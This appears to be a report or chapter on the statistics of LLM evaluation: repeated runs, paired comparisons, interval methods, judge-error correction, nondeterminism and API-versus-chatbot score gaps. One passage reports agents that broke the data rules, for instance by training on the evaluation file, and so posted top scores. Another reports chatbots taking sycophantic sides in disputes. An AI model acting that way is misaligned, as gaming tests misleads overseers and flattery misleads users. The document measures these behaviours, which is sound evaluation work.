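The design effect is the factor by which pooling understates the variance when the target is new questions. It has the same form as the factor for correlated votes, with runs in place of voters:

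$$1+(R-1)\rho$$

With five runs this is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, so the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of two. The 1,000 results give only as much information as 250 independent ones. For the fixed list, pooling makes the standard error too large, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty as random noise.

### How much repetition helped on 99 coding problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these quantities for 16 models. They took the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and had each model attempt each one in Python five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. They set the temperature to 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it. LeetCode's own tests decided whether each program passed. They dropped one problem because one model's requests for it returned nothing,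 which left 99 problems and 15,840 results. They left two models out of the summary statistics because their settings were not comparable with the other models' settings.

On average, 79.7% of problems passed on all five runs or failed on all five. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74, close to the figure for the invented airline. To express the most that repetition can achieve, the researchers divided the variance with one run by the variance with unlimited runs:

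$$1+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

This ceiling had a median of 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Because an interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. With the minimal prompt, the median ceiling was 1.29.

With the detailed prompt, GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its 495 runs on 99 problems. Pooling the runs gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide, but the correct width is about 18 points for the pass rate on new problems and about 4 points for these 99. In simulations modelled on three of the systems, pooled intervals contained the true pass rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The bootstrap draws problems at random with replacement, draws runs within each one, and recalculates the score, repeating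 this thousands of times.

Once the intervals were the right width, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were not significantly different at the 95% level. GPT-4.1 scored 0.6 points higher than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but it came out ahead in only 57% of bootstrap resamples.

New items usually improve precision more than new runs, but they also cost more. If a new item costs $c_p$ to write and check, and one run of one item costs $c_g$, the most precise design for a fixed budget uses this many runs:

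$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

In the airline's suite, the within-item variance is a third of the between-item variance. Two runs per item is best if a new question with an agreed answer costs as much as 12 runs, rising to five if it costs as much as 75.

Zhou and colleagues calculated that, for their benchmark, repeating runs is worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Misjudging the costs does little harm. For a tester who chose five runs as the best number, the interval would be 1.3% wider than necessary if problems really cost ten times as much as assumed, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much. The researchers concluded that the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to estimate the two variances, and they recommend a pilot of two or three runs.

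These figures come from one benchmark at one temperature. Many pass@*k* studies use temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, where answers vary more and the ceiling could be higher. The ceiling would also be higher for a suite with more problems of medium difficulty. The models wrote single answers, without tools or conversation, so a multi-step assistant may behave differently, though there is some evidence of the same pattern in agents. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran four models on the 165 tasks of the agent benchmark GAIA, with about ten attempts at each, and found that most tasks either always passed or always failed.

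### Comparing two versions

Suppose the airline rewrites the system prompt, runs the same 200 items once, and scores 84% instead of 80%. If the airline treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from −3.5 to +11.5 points.

A paired analysis uses the fact that both versions answered the same questions. Say the new version passes 14 items that the old one failed, and fails 6 that the old one passed. The tester scores these items +1 and −1, scores the other 180 as 0, and calculates the standard error of the average. It comes to 2.2 points, which gives an interval from −0.3 to +8.3. If the two versions' scores have standard errors $SE_A$ and $SE_B$, and their results correlate at *r* across items, the general formula is

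$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

The subtraction removes the difficulty that both versions face. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, because it needs no extra test runs.

Repeated runs are much more useful for comparing two versions than for estimating a single pass rate. Suppose that with the new prompt, 8 items that always failed now pass half the time, and 8 that passed half the time now always pass. The other 24 unpredictable items are unchanged, but about 12 of them will still give different results when each version is run once, and these account for most of the 20 disagreements. Running each version five times averages out much of this noise. The standard error falls to 1.3 points and the interval for the difference runs from 1.4 to 6.6 points, so the airline can conclude that the new prompt is better. Five runs narrow that interval by about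 41%, compared with about 11% for the interval for the old version's pass rate.

Before testing, the airline can work out how many items it needs to detect a difference of size $\delta$. Miller's formula is

$$N = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{R_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{R_B}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two versions' success rates. The other two terms are the within-item variances of versions A and B, which run $R_A$ and $R_B$ times on each item. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the squared bracket is about 7.85. In the airline's example, $\omega^2$ is 0.0184 and each within-item variance is 0.04. To detect a four-point improvement, the airline needs about 483 items if each version runs once per item, or about 169 if each runs five times.

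Miller's example requires 969 items to detect a three-point difference between two models whose item scores correlate at 0.5. Scores from two versions of the same application will often correlate more strongly, so comparing them requires fewer items.

The same idea extends to more than two systems. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on corporate finance tasks, uses a regression to compare three harnesses and gives each question its own baseline. A question that is hard for all three gets a low baseline, and the regression compares the harnesses on the differences that remain. If each harness also runs several times per question, the regression needs another term for each combination of question and harness. Without that term, the analysis counts repeated runs as independent evidence.

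### Questions that come in groups

The airline might have made its 200 items by writing 40 refund cases and phrasing each one five ways. If the assistant gets a rule wrong, it will probably fail all five phrasings of a case that depends on it. The design effect applies here too, with phrasings in place of runs. If results for phrasings of the same case correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the single-run standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.9 points. If all five phrasings always passed or failed together, the suite would be equivalent to 40 independent items, with a standard error of 6.3 points.

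Clustered standard errors allow for groups of different sizes and don't assume a single correlation:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of results, and $D_c$ is each result minus the overall average, summed over group *c*. These differences build up when the results in a group fall on the same side of the average, which raises the standard error, and cancel when they fall on opposite sides.

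On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. To compare two versions on grouped questions, a tester applies the same formula to the differences between their scores.

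### Small test suites

The intervals calculated so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is unreliable for small suites. If the assistant passes 17 of 20 items, the usual formula gives an interval from 69% to 101%. If it passes all 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the assistant can never fail.

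*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known success rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer items.

They recommend two alternatives for independent items. The first is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

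where $\hat p$ is the measured pass rate and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives 64% to 95% for 17 passes out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. An assistant with a perfect score on 20 items could still be failing about one question in six.

The second is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After *S* passes in *N* items, the success rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *N* − *S*, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 99.9%. The simulations favour this method because their true rates came from the same flat distribution it assumes. With other distributions, the interval still generally did no worse than the usual formula.

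The choice of interval hardly matters for the airline's full suite, where the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0% and the usual one is 74.5% to 85.5%. But it would matter if the airline wanted a separate pass rate for 20 questions about travelling with infants.

Both alternatives assume one result per item, so entering five runs of 20 items as 100 results would repeat the pooling mistake. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

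### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model (a statistical model, not a language model) estimates pass rates for several levels at once, such as topics and the whole suite. Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, developed software for fitting such models to AI test results. In a simple version, topic *j* has $n_j$ items and a pass rate $p_j$:

$$\text{passes}_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j,p_j), \qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma)$$

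The second part assumes that the topics' pass rates, converted to log-odds, cluster around a common centre $\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. The software estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the data. The estimate for a topic with few items therefore also uses data from the other topics, which moves it towards the centre. Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage.

As a simplified example, suppose the results from other topics count as ten extra items, eight of them passes. A topic with five passes out of five then gets an estimate of 13/15, or 87%, instead of 100%. A topic with 90 passes out of 100 gets 98/110, or 89%, so its estimate barely changes.

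Anyone using a hierarchical model still has to decide how much each topic should count. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding items and 84% of reasoning items correctly. There were over five times as many reasoning items, so a plain average over all items would be about 78%, but their hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two scores. The airline would do better to weight each topic by its share of customers' questions.

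The researchers also suggest comparing systems by their intervals: no overlap means a difference, partial overlap is inconclusive, and one interval inside the other means equivalence. This rule can mislead. After five runs, the intervals for the airline's two versions, 75% to 85% and 80% to 88%, overlap even though the paired analysis found an improvement. A narrow interval inside a wide one may only mean that the system with the wide interval has too little data.

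NIST found that hierarchical methods often measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages but require more assumptions. Those assumptions need checking. For example, a basic binomial model was a poor fit for the GAIA tasks that always passed or always failed, so Luettgau and colleagues used one that gave each task its own success rate.

Bayesian intervals can also help a tester decide when to stop. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding runs until the interval narrows to a width chosen in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a hierarchical method that stops running some test items earlier than others. But the interval has to match what the tester wants to estimate. An interval that treats the test items as fixed will keep shrinking as runs accumulate, even though extra runs add little information about items outside the test set.

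### Correcting for a fallible judge

All these calculations assume that each pass or fail is correct. An LLM judge will get some verdicts wrong, and more runs won't average out its consistent mistakes. Its verdicts can also vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that on average 13.6% of repeated identical comparisons went against the judge's majority verdict. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics directly on raw judge scores as common practice and warns against it.

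Suppose the judge passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the expected observed rate is $0.95\theta+0.20(1-\theta)$. Setting this equal to an observed 85% gives $\theta = 0.65/0.75$, or about 87%. As a check, if about 867 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes about 823 of the good ones and 27 of the bad ones, for a total of 850, or 85%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the correction as

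$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed pass rate, $q_1$ is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and $q_0$ is the share of bad answers that it fails. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978.

With this judge, the raw score is too high when the application's true pass rate is below 80% and too low when it is above 80%. An application with a true rate of 50% would score 57.5%, and one with a true rate of 95% would score about 91%. Differences between versions also shrink by a quarter, so a true improvement of four percentage points looks like three.

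The airline has to estimate the judge's error rates by having people label some answers that the judge has also graded. If they label $m_1$ good answers and $m_0$ bad ones, and the judge grades *n* independent test answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

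The first term comes from the test answers, and the other two from the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the airline runs each item several times, it should replace the first term with the variance of the item averages divided by the number of items.

With 200 test answers, the raw 85% has a standard error of 2.5 points. The correction raises this to 3.4 points even if the airline knows the judge's error rates exactly. If the airline estimates those rates from 50 good and 50 bad answers, the standard error is 5.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 96%. Unlimited test answers would reduce the standard error only to 3.7 points, because the error rates would still be uncertain.

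Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how many good and bad answers to label. Here most of the labelling uncertainty concerns good answers because they are very common. Labelling 80 good and 20 bad answers reduces the standard error to 4.7 points.

Human labels alone can be more precise than a corrected judge. If people graded 100 randomly chosen answers and the airline ignored the judge, the standard error would be 3.4 points. Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human result and uses the judge to adjust it:

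$$\hat\theta = H+\lambda\,(J_{\text{rest}}-J_{\text{lab}})$$

Here *H* is the share of labelled answers that people passed, $J_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of those answers that the judge passed, and $J_{\text{rest}}$ is the share of the other test answers that the judge passed. The tester chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. With 100 labelled answers and 200 others, the airline's standard error would be about 2.8 points.

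According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), testers using the older correction can reuse one set of labels for several models if the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labelled answers from the particular model under test. Lee and colleagues add that the older correction remains unbiased when the test answers differ in distribution from the labelled ones, provided the error rates don't change. But it works badly with a weak judge. If a judge passes 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the correction divides by the difference between these rates, 0.1, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the result.

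A judge's error rates may well change from one version of the assistant to the next, for instance if the new version makes mistakes that the judge also makes. If the airline's judge began to pass 30% of bad answers instead of 20%, an observed pass rate of 85% would correspond to a true rate of 84.6%, but the old correction would give 86.7%. The airline therefore needs some new human labels whenever it makes a major change to the assistant.

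## Experiments that repeat an unchanged test

A tester can measure within-item variance by repeating a test without deliberately changing anything. Researchers have done this for single tokens, whole agents and LLM judges, and in some experiments they also identified why the results varied.

Random sampling is the most obvious cause. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but repeated outputs still differ.

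### Rounding at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

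A model computes each token's score by adding up long lists of products, and rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes changes in that order to batching. When a server handles many requests together, each processor core can do whole sums by itself. When there are few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial totals. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the rounding in everyone's results.

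Thinking Machines Lab argues that an unchanged test can give different results because a customer's request is rarely processed in the same batch twice. The same batch gives the same result every time. Another common explanation, which also appears in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), is that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that this plays no part when a model generates text.

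Yuan and colleagues give an example in which rounding decided between two almost equally likely words. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model produced "have" instead.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. An airline that rents a model would need its provider to install the fix and accept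 the slower service.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. On 500 other maths problems, it was 1.04 points. The first figure is larger partly because each changed answer in a set of 30 moves the score by 3.3 points. With a 32-bit format, the figures fell to 0 and 0.12, but that format doubles memory use and running time. The researchers changed these settings deliberately, so the results apply to testers whose provider moves requests between different machines. Reruns on one machine may vary less.

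The effect also appears on hosted services. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Atil and colleagues found double-digit percentage swings in accuracy when they repeated the same tests at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues report that Atil's group also found longer outputs to be less consistent.

### Which tokens are vulnerable

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the token probabilities directly. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, batched each test question with one to 15 others, and repeated each set-up 50 times. They stopped comparing where any run produced a different token, so every probability they compared followed the same text.

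Most probabilities hardly moved. The variation was large only for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, although the underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere. The conversion from scores to probabilities explains the difference. If only two tokens are possible and the gap between their scores changes by a small amount $\delta$, the probability *p* of the first changes by approximately

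$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.1. Rounding is therefore more likely to change an answer that contains many close choices, and longer answers are more likely to contain them.

Rounding also affects output at temperatures above zero, as Fu and colleagues argue, but a shift in probability from 50% to 52.5% changes few draws. The random draw will usually cause much more variation.

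Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches. Both results can hold because the experiments differed. Fu and colleagues used a single chip and put different questions alongside the test question, while Yuan and colleagues compared the same batch size on two and four chips.

### Inputs that change without the tester's knowledge

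An application can also give different answers because the model inside it received different inputs. If the airline updates its policy index overnight, the Lisbon question may retrieve a different passage the next morning. To check for this, the airline can save the retrieved text with each run, then replay the saved text to the model. Any remaining variation must have another cause.

Some inputs are harder to save because the tester never sees them, such as the hidden date that Willison found in GPT-5. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a date matters. The researchers gave nine open-weight models the same questions with each date in 2024, one at a time, in the system prompt, and kept all other settings fixed. None of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date.

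The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice tests, 4.8 on writing code and 7.8 on grade-school maths. No date was good for models in general. Two models' scores on the same date were on the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

These gaps exaggerate the risk to an ordinary test because they compare the best and worst of 365 results, which will be far apart even if most are close together. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is nearly six standard deviations. The researchers also made a fairer comparison, using the standard deviation of one Llama model's accuracy on one test. It was 0.78% of the average when they changed either the date or the wording of the system prompt, 0.61% when they changed the batch size and 0.52% when they changed the number format. The date therefore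 seems to matter about as much as a small edit to the instructions.

OpenAI's servers insert the date for GPT-5.1, so the researchers ran three tests on that model twice a day for a week, at temperature zero. Scores were always the same for both runs on a given day but varied by up to 4% between days. A tester would have mistaken this variation for random noise by running the tests once a day, and would have missed it by running them twice in one afternoon. Something else on the servers could have changed that week, but the open-weight experiments make the date a plausible cause.

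Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date or fixing it and reporting which one was used. This works when the airline compares two versions of its assistant. But real customers write throughout the year and may need the date to work out a deadline, so the airline should test with several dates to estimate performance for them.

### How a small difference grows in a chain of calls

An agent's early output affects which tools it calls, what they return and what the model reads next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents. At one model's recommended temperature of 1.0, half of the run pairs had diverged by the fifth token. At temperature zero, half had diverged by the 56th token, still within the first 1% of the run.

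In one case, the task for two runs at temperature zero was to add a feature to the Paginator class in Django, a large software project. The first 93 tokens of both runs were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and completed the task. The pair shows how a difference in phrasing can lead to a different tool call and then to different evidence, though one pair can't prove that the wording caused the failure.

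Many differences between outputs disappear in later steps. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose treating two outputs as equivalent if they match in every property that later steps use. Two drafts that promise the Lisbon customer €214 in different words are equivalent if the next step only checks the amount. Outputs with different reservation numbers are not equivalent if the next step looks up the booking, because the lookup will return different records. An application can therefore limit how far variation spreads by checking the properties that matter between steps. The paper cites experiments by Dhage in which forcing the choice of tool and checking the final output gave mixed results, but checking the agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool call removed the remaining variation in most set-ups.

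### Reruns of whole agents

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much the score on a full test varies when the test is repeated. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent tries to fix a reported problem in real software, and automated tests check whether it succeeded.

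The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero, which a team might do to make results more repeatable, didn't reduce the spread. One Qwen model still scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting, and another model's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. These figures apply to performance on the same 500 tasks, not on new ones.

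Scores on LiveMCPBench, a test of agents that use many outside tools, varied much more between reruns. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one agent 23 times on the same 95 tasks. Its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation is a better figure than the range to compare with the coding results, because the range tends to widen with more runs.

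Part of this variation came from the scoring. For each task, one language model call writes a new list of criteria and a second call grades the agent's work against it, so the same work could pass under one list and fail under another. The researchers did not grade saved runs repeatedly, so they could not separate the agent's variation from the scorer's.

The size of the spread offers another clue. If the tasks were independent and each had the same 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation between runs would be

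$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694\times0.306}{95}} = 4.7\text{ points}$$

Some tasks will be easier than others, which should make the figure smaller. The observed figure of 5.4 points suggests that some runs had a problem that affected many tasks at once, such as an unavailable tool server. Twenty-three runs are too few to be certain, but a log of failed tool calls could show whether this happened.

A third experiment gave each run a score instead of a pass or fail. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times and measured the finished programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings' averages differed by only 0.0095.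 When each pairing was judged on three runs, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

Here the variation clearly came from what the agents did. Retraining the same finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002, and scoring it on a million flights gave a standard error of about 0.0005. But the agents used hosted models, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka can't say how much of the variation came from sampling and how much from changes on the servers.

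Repetition also exposed a rare problem. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, for instance by training on the evaluation file, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. At that rate, a tester who made three runs would have a 9% chance of seeing at least one violation, and it would probably look like the best result.

### Reruns of LLM judges

Testers can study a judge separately by giving it the same saved answers again. In the experiment described earlier, Yagubyan also had two small OpenAI models score each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. About 45% of the variance in these scores came from the judge giving the same answer different scores. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

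The 45% figure partly reflects the choice of answers. Yagubyan deliberately picked strong ones, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so they differed little in quality. With a mix of good and bad answers, the same amount of judge noise would be a smaller share of the total. The margin of error is therefore more useful to other testers than the percentage.

Lowering the two judge models' temperature from 1 to 0 made their choices between two answers more consistent. The share of verdicts that differed from the judge's majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. The experiment shuffled the order of the two answers, so a preference for whichever came first may have caused some of these disagreements.

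Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested a larger judge, GPT-4.1, on 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The judge compared two models' saved answers to each prompt, in both orders. Yorke used a dated snapshot at temperature zero and completed all the runs on one day. Three runs with the standard instructions gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Each prompt could result in a win for either model or a tie, and this result differed between any two runs on an average of 21.2% of prompts.

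### How a steady total can hide changing results

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Between Yorke's first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the total reflected only the net difference of 7.

When the airline's 200 questions are run twice, about 16 change between pass and fail, so test–retest agreement is 92%. If each of the 16 is equally likely to change in either direction, the net change is typically about $\sqrt{16}$, or four questions, which moves the score by two points. With 2,000 questions of the same kind, about 160 would change, for a net change of about 13, or 0.6 points. A bigger test suite makes the overall score steadier, but it doesn't make the assistant more consistent for a particular customer.

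*SWE-agent* (2024) reports the same pattern for an early coding agent. Across six runs, the agent solved an average of 17.9% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Yet it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so many of its successes came on tasks it did not solve every time.

A steady total may be enough to compare two models, but not if the airline uses individual verdicts to decide which replies a person should review. Even rankings can change between runs when scores are close. Yorke found that three runs of an unchanged test ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th among 28.

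Testers can often predict which items will be unstable. When Yorke's judge had rated two answers as equal, a rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time, compared with about 5% when it had rated one answer much better. A tester with a limited budget can therefore repeat the items with close ratings first.

### Errors that repeat every time

High test–retest agreement shows that a system is consistent, but the system can still be wrong every time. For example, the airline's euro filter would delete the refund sentence on every run, so test–retest agreement on the Lisbon question would be 100%.

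Repeating a test can also repeat an error in its answer key. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a task in τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which a user cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but failed because the answer key required $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. A rerun that gave the same correct answer would fail again, and only someone who read the task could find the mistake.

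Making a judge more repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. Yorke also told GPT-4.1 to return a verdict without reasoning and removed several other instructions. Reruns then changed only 5.6% of outcomes, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. To find out whether those extra ties were correct, the airline would need people to grade some of the same answers.

Reruns made close together also can't reveal the effect of anything they share, such as the date or the search index. The airline could run its suite twice in one afternoon and then once a day for two weeks. If the scores vary much more across the two weeks than between the two afternoon runs, it should look for an input or a component that has changed.

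## Experiments that send the same benchmark to an API and a chatbot

Rerunning a test shows how far apart two scores can be when nothing has deliberately changed. This helps a tester judge differences in scores between a model's API and the chatbot built on it. Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven chatbots and to the APIs of their underlying models. Scores were usually higher through the API, but the gap varied greatly from one test to another, and sometimes the chatbot scored higher.

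### Seven chatbots and nine benchmarks

The seven systems were two versions of ChatGPT (GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking), three of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (Fast and Thinking). The researchers matched each one to the closest model in the provider's API. They matched both Gemini systems to a single model, with its reasoning level set to low or high.

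The 858 questions came from six benchmarks that test general abilities: ARC (science exams), GSM8K (school maths), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), MMLU (academic subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande. A WinoGrande question is a sentence with a gap and two options for filling it, for example "The trunk wouldn't fit in the car because the ___ was too big."

The other three benchmarks measure problems that a chatbot's extra layers might affect. BBQ (200 questions) tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups. AA-Omniscience (200 questions) asks for expert facts, which the model gives in free text. The third measures sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. It has 100 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In one post the writer is in the right, and in the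 other the roles are reversed. A model fails the pair if it sides with the writer both times.

Each system answered every question five times through the API and five times through the chatbot between 6 March and 24 May 2026. The researchers opened five new accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, three on Claude Pro and three on Google AI Pro for the experiment.

### What the controls rule out

| Control | Difference that it removes |
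|---|---|
| Same subscription and visible settings for all of a provider's accounts, on one network | Different service for different customers |
| Memory and chat history off, new browser profile for each trial | Information from earlier conversations |
| Tools off | Answers from web searches |
| API and chatbot requests sent within seconds of each other | Model updates between the two tests |
| Responses converted to plain text and graded by the same software | Formatting that affects the grading |

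To control for timing, software waited until every session had selected its model and prepared the question, then submitted all the questions together. Gemini had no switch for web search, so both the API and the chatbot were instructed not to use it, which works only if the model complies.

The grading software found a usable answer in 99.9% of responses. One researcher checked 1,280 responses by hand, mostly ones marked wrong, and agreed with the software on 98.7% of them.

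A provider might still treat two identical-looking accounts differently. The researchers compared three accounts for each of four chatbots on BBQ and found no significant differences between the accounts. GPT 5.3 Instant had the widest spread, with scores of 90.7%, 93.8% and 93.9%.

The paper's main text says that every question went into a new chat, but an appendix says that the BBQ questions followed one another in a single session, with the earlier ones as conversation history. Sharing a session probably made little difference. When the researchers gave each BBQ question its own chat, Claude Haiku scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%.

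### The average gap, and what lies behind it

The gap between the API and the interface averaged 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1 and a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. For this interval, the researchers treated the nine benchmarks as a sample of the many they could have used. When they kept the benchmarks fixed and resampled only the questions, the estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 3.6. The direction of the average gap is therefore fairly certain, but its size depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

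Testing seven systems on nine benchmarks gave 63 comparisons between the API and the chatbot. The difference was statistically significant in 42 of them, with scores higher through the API in 40 and through the chatbot in two. Those two were both for GPT 5.3 Instant, which scored 91.3% through ChatGPT and 88.3% through the API on HellaSwag, and 93.9% through ChatGPT and 91.5% through the API on BBQ.

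The largest gap was on the sycophancy test, where Claude Haiku scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the chatbot. The chatbot sided with both writers in 56% of pairs, about twice as often as the API did. Two other models had 19-point gaps. Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 85.8% through the API and 66.8% in the chatbot on the same test, and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% and 75.0% on WinoGrande, where random guessing would score about 50% because each question has two options.

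A few results like these account for much of the average gap. The sycophancy test makes up nearly two fifths of it, and the average gap on the other eight benchmarks is 2.3 points. In the table, gaps are in percentage points and each benchmark counts equally.

| System | Average gap | Gap without sycophancy test | Test–retest agreement, API | Test–retest agreement, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
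| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.0 | 2.7 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 5.0 | 4.5 | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.5 | 2.6 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
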